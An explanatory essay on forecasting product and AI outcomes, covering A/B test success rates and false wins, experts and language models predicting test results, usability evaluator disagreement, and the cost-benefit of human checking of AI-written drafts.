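In biology, forecasters predicted that AI would match experts on a test later than it did, and then overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help. These errors may be connected. By the time of the survey about the laboratory trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Someone who had just learned that AI was better than expected could easily have concluded that it would also be more useful to novices.

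Forecasters made similar errors elsewhere. They underestimated benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament and overestimated how much time AI would save programmers in METR's first trial. But the evidence that they overestimate practical effects comes from only two trials with forecasts collected beforehand, and both used models from the first half of 2025. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would be too high in both trials a quarter of the time.

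Repeating the laboratory trial would provide another check on the forecasts. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, but this close agreement doesn't show how certain the forecasters could be. In a group of 77, each additional success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so luck could easily put the result outside that range. The forecasters may also have reacted too strongly to a single imprecise trial. If a quarter of novices succeed with newer models, the forecasters will have gone from overestimating AI's practical help to underestimating it.

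## Product teams predicting how users will respond to a design change

Trials like METR's and Active Site's are slow and expensive, so forecasters have had only a few earlier ones to learn from. Companies with large websites, however, constantly test their own product changes. In a controlled online experiment, or A/B test, software randomly shows each user either the current version of a page or a changed one, then compares what the two groups do. A team that builds a change is usually predicting that it will improve some metric, such as sales, and the test shows within a week or two whether it did. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025).

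### How often the ideas work

Most changes that product teams think worth building don't improve the metric they target. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports success rates of 33% for Microsoft as a whole, 15% for its search engine Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Netflix and Google's advertising business, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Success is rarer in mature products, probably because teams have already found the easier improvements.

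These rates are rough. The Microsoft and Bing figures come from papers by people who ran experiments there, but the Netflix figure is an opinion reported in a 2007 book, which says the company considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites a success rate as low as 3.9% for Google, while Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, give 10% to 20% for some measures at Google and Bing. Companies also count successes in different ways.

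Low success rates are evidence of poor forecasting only if teams expected most of their ideas to succeed. If a test is easy to run, it makes sense to try an idea with a 10% chance of working, and a team that put the chance at 10% would be well calibrated even though most such ideas fail.

In 2012, a team at Bing misjudged an employee's suggestion to lengthen ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below. The team gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, the experiment set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. Such alarms usually point to a serious bug, such as recording the same revenue twice, but repeated experiments confirmed the increase. The change raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. At that rate, the delay cost about $50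 million.

Bing has also overestimated an idea's value. It spent more than $25 million over about two years adding Facebook and Twitter results to its search pages, and dropped the project after experiments found no significant effect on its main metrics. *Introduction and Motivation* presents such cases because they were surprising, so they don't show how often teams misrank their ideas.

### How many wins are false

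When few ideas work, a fair share of the apparent successes are due to chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly help. Its tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect a real improvement 80% of the time, so they find 80 of the 100. The other 900 ideas do nothing, but 2.5% of them, or about 22, pass as improvements by luck. The share of declared wins that are false is

$$\frac{0.025\times 0.9}{0.025\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 22\%.$$

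Kohavi and colleagues work this out for several success rates. Tests with too few users have less power, which makes the problem much worse:

| Success rate | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| 15% (Bing) | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| 10% (Booking.com, Netflix, Google's ads) | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| 8% (Airbnb search) | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The formula treats the success rate as the share of ideas that truly help. If 10% is instead the share of tests that the company declared wins, the share of false wins hardly changes (23%). The distinction matters more for very low rates. If 3.9% of tests win, about 1.8% of ideas truly help, and roughly six wins in ten are false. The formula also treats every unsuccessful idea as having no effect. Some do harm, and these are less likely to win by chance, so the real share of false wins may be lower.

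Repeating winning tests removes most false wins. If 22% of wins are false and the company runs each winning test again, less than 1% of the ideas that win twice are useless. Bing's search-relevance team credits an improvement only on the basis of a second experiment.

Knowing the usual size of effects also helps teams spot false wins. *Power Analysis is Essential* reports that gains are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. It therefore expresses strong scepticism about a 2023 paper's claim that rounded corners increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a larger claim, a 337% increase in conversions (visits that end in a purchase or another action the company wants). The new page got 12 conversions from 75 visitors, compared with 3 from 82 for the old one. The result was statistically significant, but a test that small had only a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement.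 Even at Microsoft's success rate, a significant result from such a test would more likely be false than true.

### Experts guessing the winner

Success rates describe many ideas together, but other studies ask people to predict the results of individual tests. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) cites a survey by Ron Kohavi, who built Microsoft's experimentation platform, in which more than 200 people who work with experiments guessed the outcomes of eight real A/B tests. They got an average of 2.3 right, and nobody won the prize he offered for getting six.

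If each question had three possible answers (better, worse or no clear difference), a random guesser would average 2.7 correct answers and get six or more right about 2% of the time. About four of the 200 people should therefore have won by luck. Nobody did, which suggests that people shared mistaken ideas about what works rather than guessing at random.

The paper's own study points the same way. Fifteen specialists in raising conversion rates picked the winners of real tests and were right 48.5% of the time, when tossing a coin would average 50%. Their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests, and the answers they felt most confident about were right 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another much more than chance would predict. With $n$ experts whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent opinions is

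$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{15}{1+14\times 0.54}\approx 1.8.$$

A manager who consulted all fifteen and found that most of them agreed would therefore have learned very little.

There is some evidence that people predict better than chance. GoodUI, a website that collects A/B tests, analysed 70,149 guesses about which of two versions had won and found that about 59% were right. The specialists' result is roughly consistent with this, since its margin of uncertainty includes a true accuracy of about 58%. Accuracy on individual tests ranged from about 13% to 94%, so the effects of some changes are quite predictable, while most people misjudge others. Both studies offered only two answers, so people couldn't predict that a change would make no detectable difference, which is a common result.

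### Usability specialists and the evaluator effect

Usability specialists make a more specific kind of forecast when they inspect an interface and predict where people will get stuck. They often hardly agree with one another, unlike the conversion specialists, who agreed too much. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) describes four experiments in which individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems.

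Evaluators still disagree about usability problems when they watch the same users. For *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four people analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20% appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found such disagreement among both novice and experienced evaluators, and about both minor and severe problems. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, measured as the number of problems both found divided by the number found by at least one of them. Two people who each list 20 problems and have 10 in common would have 33% agreement.

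Rolf Molich has organised a series of studies in which professionals evaluate the same product independently. In the first, four commercial laboratories tested a calendar program and found 4, 25, 35 and 98 problems, only one of which appeared on every list. In a later study, he gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car-rental website. They found more than 200 problems, and more than half of the group noticed only a few of these.

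In another study in the series, seventeen leading teams evaluated a hotel's booking site. Eight tried to predict users' problems by inspecting the site themselves, and nine watched people use it. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, combined the teams' reports into 145 distinct problems. The inspectors missed 39 of the 111 problems that came up in the user tests (35%), and 34 of the 106 problems they reported (32%) did not come up in any user test.

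These figures probably make the inspectors look worse than they were. Of the 73 problems on which the two methods disagreed, 54 were each reported by only one team, and a second round of user tests might well have missed many of them. Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between the methods. The count also depends on judgements such as whether unreadable text on two screens is one problem or two.

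Inspection works less well early in a project, when a team can still make changes easily. Lauesen and Musgrove estimate that specialists who look at a paper mock-up miss about half of the real problems, and that about half of the problems they predict are false. The specialists can't try the product, so they tend to judge it one screen at a time instead of following a task from start to finish.

### Language models as simulated users

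Several companies have tried using language models to simulate their customers, hoping to compare designs without waiting for an experiment. Early evidence that this works was weak. *AgentA/B* (2025) reports that simulated shoppers on Amazon's website matched the direction of the result in one real experiment, which random guessing would do half the time.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) ran a much larger check on 67 past tests of marketing designs at Amazon. For each test, they gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each would click on the old version and on the new one. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the tests.

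Someone who always predicted an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were also so small and noisy that a repeat of the same experiment would have agreed with the original only 69% of the time. The simulation tended to predict improvements, which helped its score because most of the recorded effects were positive. Hut and Masoero therefore don't regard the 70% score as clear evidence that the simulation could tell good designs from bad ones. When they used it to sort tests into "launch", "don't launch" and "unclear", it matched the real results 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random sorting.

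The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. In 16 of the tests, Hut and Masoero corrected it using the customers' real behaviour from before the experiment, which made the squared error about 77 times smaller. But since the real effects were close to zero, shrinking every prediction towards zero would also have reduced the error a lot. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify found that a language model understated the effect of headlines from the website Upworthy, with its uncorrected answers showing only 39% of the effect on real readers. A team using simulated effects therefore needs real results from its own users to correct them.

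Another Amazon group reports higher accuracy in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated users correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% of 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of 20 that measured subscriptions. But the group had started with more than 90 tests and removed over half because the real results were unclear. A product team can't exclude such tests, since it doesn't know in advance which results will be unclear.

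Accuracy also depended heavily on how Benomar and colleagues asked the question. On the click tests, it was 75% when they showed the model both versions and had it rate each from 1 to 10, but 40% when they showed it each version separately. They chose the best format using the same 40 tests, so accuracy would probably be lower on new ones. Image order can matter too. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports that several models tended to choose whichever design came second.

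A model may be more useful if it doesn't have to make a prediction for every test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* describes one that made predictions for only half of the tests. Those predictions were better than chance, and roughly 65% accurate if each version won equally often. A team could use such a model to decide which ideas to test first, and still test the ones without a prediction.

### Why practice may not improve the forecasts

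Product teams seem to come closer than most technology forecasters to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning, because they run frequent tests and get results within weeks on a metric they chose beforehand. But experience doesn't always bring much skill. *Introduction and Motivation* quotes Regis Hadiaris of the mortgage company Quicken Loans, who said that after five years of running tests he could guess the outcome correctly only about 33% of the time.

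One reason may be that people don't write down their forecasts, so a designer never finds out, for example, that the ideas she felt sure about succeeded no more often than the rest.

The feedback is also noisier than it looks. On a site where 3.7% of visitors convert, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 42,000 visitors for each version, according to Kohavi and colleagues. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1% improvement takes about 4 million. Many companies will never have that many visitors in a test, so their designers will see real improvements fail and useless changes win, and may learn the wrong lessons.

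Even an accurate short-term result may be a poor guide to a design change's long-term effect. A search engine can raise its revenue this month by filling the page with ads, but some users will eventually leave. A better layout can also look worse at first, because people who are used to the old one may do worse until they learn the new one. A designer who learns only from two-week results will get better at predicting them, but may get worse at judging what is good for the product.

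### Recording a probability and an effect size

A team can easily fix the first of these problems by having everyone involved write down two forecasts before each test: the probability that the test will show a significant improvement, and the expected size of the effect, with an 80% interval. People can learn from the second forecast even when the test finds no significant difference. It can also reveal that a designer who is usually right about the direction of an effect overestimates its size, for example by expecting gains of 5% when the real ones are 0.5%.

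The first forecast has to predict the test result rather than whether the idea helps. Someone who thinks an idea has a 50% chance of helping should give a lower probability of a win, because the test can miss a real improvement. If the test has 80% power and a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of passing, the probability of a win is $0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.025$, or about 41%.

The natural baseline for these forecasts is the team's own success rate. Suppose 10 of 100 tested ideas win. Forecasting 10% for every idea gives a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). A designer gives 28 of the ideas a 25% chance, and 7 of them win. She gives the other 72 a 4% chance, and 3 of them win. Her Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.081, but a team that tested just her 28 favourites would have found 7 of the 10 winners with 28 tests instead of 100.

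The designer's lead over the baseline would reach two standard errors after about 270 tests. A designer who launches twenty tests a year would need more than a decade to run that many, but a large company can collect 270 forecasts in weeks if several people predict each other's tests. The company should also score their combined forecast.

In *A/B Testing Throwdown*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) invited practitioners to publicly register the effects they expected from two design patterns before live experiments began. The organisers believe that people with enough experience can predict the effects of some patterns.

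To learn about long-run effects, a team can keep a small random group of users on the old version for six months after a launch and record a separate forecast of how they will differ from other users at the end. Few changes are important enough to justify this, but for those that are, comparing the short-term and six-month forecasts with their results would show whether the team's short-term successes last.

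## Deciding how much human checking an AI assistant needs

A product team that adds an AI assistant has to decide whether a person should check every draft the assistant writes. The decision depends on how often the drafts will contain errors, which is a capability forecast, and how many of those errors a checker will catch, which is a use forecast. An A/B test may not settle the question, because customers can take months to notice an error and may never report it.

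### A worked example

In this invented example, a check costs $1 of somebody's time, a missed error costs $40, and the checker catches 70% of errors. If 5% of drafts contain an error, checking 100 drafts costs $100 and catches 3.5 errors on average, which saves $140. If only 2% contain an error, the same checks save $56, less than they cost.

In general, let $q$ be the error rate, $s$ the share of errors the checker catches, $c$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of a missed error. Checking pays when

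$$q>\frac{c}{sL}=\frac{1}{0.7\times 40}\approx 3.6\%.$$

If the checkers grow less attentive and catch only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.25%, so checking is no longer worthwhile at a 5% error rate either.

| Error rate | Net gain per check, 70% caught | Net gain per check, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$0.44 | −$0.68 |
| 5% | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| 8% | +$1.24 | +$0.28 |

A designer who forecast the 5% error rate exactly but assumed that checkers would stay alert would lose 20 cents on every check. The designer could drop the check or try to make checkers more alert. At that error rate, getting them back to 70% is worth 60 cents a draft, which could pay for shorter shifts or a better screen layout.

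The two forecasts are also connected, because people tend to look less carefully for errors that rarely turn up. If a new model cuts the error rate from 8% to 4% but the share of errors people catch falls from 70% to 40%, 2.4% of drafts go out with an error, the same as before.

### Error rates and catch rates in medicine

Some hospitals already use AI to draft messages to patients, so medicine offers real figures for both forecasts. *What’s Going On With Me* reports that 31 of 860 sentences (3.6%) in patient letters written by GPT-4 were medically incorrect. The threshold in the example is also 3.6%, but it applies to whole drafts. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence letter would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one. A designer who uses a published error rate therefore has to check whether it counts sentences or documents. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4.

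PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts of patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately, which suggests a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Physicians might do better with patients they know, or worse on a busy day when errors are rarer than four in 18.

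Other checkers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. Errors were very common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the checker has to notice what is missing.

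A second AI system could do the checking instead. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which can be a serious drawback. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an AI system that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from a different model family made 2.3 and was the only one to raise accuracy significantly.

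Human checkers raise false alarms too. If the checker in the invented example also needlessly rewrites 5% of the good drafts, at a cost of $4 each, the threshold rises from 3.6% to 4.3%.

### The cost of a check

Forecasts of how much time an assistant will save often leave out the time people spend reviewing its work. Lobentanzer cites Microsoft's claim that its note-taking tool DAX saves clinicians five minutes per patient encounter. One study measured a saving of about 46 seconds per patient and found that clinicians spent more time on records after hours. For messages to patients, NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds each, which reviewing may offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave physicians with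 more editing. A team should time its checkers instead of asking them how long checks take, since the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

The invented example also treats every check as equally thorough. Lijo models checking as a search in which the worker decides how long to look. If finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

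$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

Lijo's example assumes an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and a loss of 600 minutes if it is missed. Checking then saves time overall only when the error rate exceeds about 0.85%. At any higher rate, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time still misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts. A better model therefore reduces checking time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its error rate falls below that threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile.

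Trusting the model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who underestimates it tenfold spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. It is unknown whether people would react as strongly.

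### When people and AI do better together

Human checking is one way to combine a person with an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on human-AI combinations, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

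| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This would also help explain why AI alone often outscored novices who used it to answer biology questions.

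The average loss of 0.23 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the combination was compared with the higher of two noisy scores, which is partly high by luck. About 85% of the effect sizes also came from tasks with a fixed set of options, which differ from checking a draft.

The useful comparison is between a person working with the AI and whatever the company would use instead. If the law requires a person to take responsibility for each message, the alternative is a person working alone, and adding the AI will probably help. If the company would otherwise send the AI's drafts unchecked, checkers who are less accurate than the AI may introduce more errors than they remove.

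The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each step.

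### Telling which drafts to check

People are bad at picking out the drafts most likely to be wrong, which makes it hard to save work by checking only those. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

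Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When people overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People also overestimated the models' accuracy in general, but this may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Anyone who expected normal performance would have guessed too high.

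Using the model's own confidence to choose which drafts to check would help. Suppose 3% of drafts contain errors and checkers catch 70% of the errors they see. At the original prices, checking every draft loses money. A confidence filter with an AUC of about 0.75 might flag 30% of the drafts and include 65% of the errors. The flagged drafts would have an error rate of 6.5%, and checking only those would gain about $25 per 100 drafts written. A person choosing the same number of drafts with an AUC of 0.6 would include about 43% of the errors and gain only $6. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUCs for models' confidence on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so a filter will still miss many errors.

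Users may also decide what to check from a few early impressions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people seeing how an AI answered one question and then judging whether it would get another right, using questions from 79 tasks. The researchers trained a model to imitate these judgements and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who rely on the AI whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demand 99% confidence, because its good answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. The scores at the 99% threshold were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model), and the users were simulated, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

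*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) finds that people form one overall impression of an AI and apply it across tasks. Someone who has seen an assistant correct grammar well may check its travel plans less carefully than she should.

Teaching people how an AI assistant works may not help them catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) predicted that this training would make people accept fewer faulty suggestions. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions that people accepted contained errors if they had learned how the system worked, compared with 22% if they had learned only how to use it. In the main experiment, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant designed to make occasional grammatical mistakes. Those who had learned how it worked found it easier to use but left more errors in their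 letters, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted and the pilot had suggested. The researchers suspect that these people trusted the assistant too much.

### Updates that make users worse

Replacing an AI model with a more accurate one can make people's decisions worse if the new model makes mistakes where the old one didn't. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. Accepting the AI's recommendation earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the computer work out the answer, which neither earned nor lost them anything. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

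After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers whose updated AI made no new kinds of error did better than before. Those whose updated AI failed on different objects did worse than they would have with the old AI, until they learned the new pattern of errors.

At these prices, the loss can be large. A worker who knows the first AI's weaknesses perfectly accepts its recommendations on 80 of 100 objects, all of them right, and earns $3.20. If the new AI's 15 errors all fall among those 80 objects and she keeps accepting its recommendations on them, she gets 65 right and 15 wrong and earns 20 cents.

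Ordinary retraining often creates new errors. When Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on more data to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, every classifier became more accurate overall, but the new versions were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. Penalising new errors during training reduced them, often with little loss of accuracy. A team that buys its model can't do this, but it can save past drafts that were correct and, before switching to a new version, count how many similar tasks that version gets wrong.

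Evidence about chatbot updates is thinner. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users' expectations go out of date when developers don't explain what has changed, and that some users may assume the newest version is better. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that a new model may prompt users to start exploring again. That would help them learn its weaknesses, but chat logs don't show whether they caught more errors.

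### Planning with a range of error rates

The main difficulty for a designer planning next year's checking is that she doesn't know what the error rate will be, and a single estimate doesn't show that uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she gives a 40% chance to an error rate of 1%, 30% to 3% and 30% to 8%. The other figures are as before, including the 70% of errors that checkers catch.

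Her median of 3% is below the 3.6% threshold, which suggests dropping the check, but her mean of 3.7% is above it. The mean is the right figure to use because the cost of errors grows in proportion to their number, and the 8% case would be expensive. On 10,000 drafts a year, checking all of them has an expected gain of $360.

If she knew the true rate, she would check only if it were 8%, and her expected gain would be $3,720. Knowing the rate is therefore worth up to $3,360 a year, provided she can still change the design when she learns it.

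A short trial would provide most of that value. Suppose experts check 100 drafts at $5 each and catch every error, and the designer keeps the check only if they find four or more errors. The trial costs $500 and raises the expected gain by about $3,000, so it is worth paying up to $2,500 to make the checking step easy to switch off. If the company sends only 1,000 drafts a year, the trial adds about $300 in the first year, which doesn't cover its cost unless the result stays valid for longer. The trial would also be wasted if every plausible error rate were below the threshold.

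Some organisations will want evidence that the error rate is below a threshold before they stop checking. Lijo calculates that showing this with 95% confidence requires a sample of drafts with no errors, and that the number of drafts needed is about three divided by the threshold, or 83 for a threshold of 3.6%. But a model with an error rate of 2%, which is below that threshold, would pass this test only about 19% of the time. This standard makes sense if dropping the check by mistake would be disastrous, but in the invented example it would usually keep an unprofitable check in place.

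The trial also has to measure what share of errors the checkers catch. If they catch 40%, the designer's mean error rate of 3.7% no longer justifies a check. Suppose she plants 30 known errors among the drafts and takes 17 or more catches to mean a 70% catch rate, and fewer to mean 40%. She will then mistake one rate for the other about 4% to 5% of the time. She should spread the planted errors over several weeks, because checkers may be much more alert on their first day. If she writes down both forecasts beforehand, as product teams can do for A/B tests, she will be able to see which one was wrong.

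### Forecasting or building for revision

One objection to forecasting is that AI changes too quickly for it to be worthwhile, so designers should make the checking step easy to change and wait to see what happens. Capability forecasts give this view some support. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated the best score on a hacking benchmark by 20 points when forecasting only a year ahead. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also acknowledge that findings about earlier AI systems may not apply to newer ones.

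But their own results suggest that forecasts of how people behave stay accurate longer than forecasts of how the model performs. Their two analyses covered different experiments and mostly different kinds of AI, and both found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. A team could reasonably revise its estimate of the model's error rate every few months and put more effort into forecasting how its checkers will behave.

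A process built for revision also works only if someone notices when it needs revising. If the invented company drops the check and the error rate turns out to be 8%, it loses $1.24 a draft compared with checking. Over three months it would lose $3,100, nearly all of what the ability to switch was worth for the year. Carefully reviewing a small sample of drafts every week would help the company notice the problem sooner. But frequent changes would make users relearn when to trust the assistant.

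Revising the decision later is the better approach for cases like an online shop's replies about deliveries, where errors do little harm, customers complain quickly, and the check can be turned on in a day. Forecasting deserves more effort when a wrong choice is hard to undo. A hospital that stops checking messages to patients may harm someone before it learns of its mistake, and a company that dismisses its trained checkers can't get them back in a week. In those cases, it makes sense to keep the check until a trial on the organisation's own drafts supports removing it, and to repeat the trial whenever the model changes.
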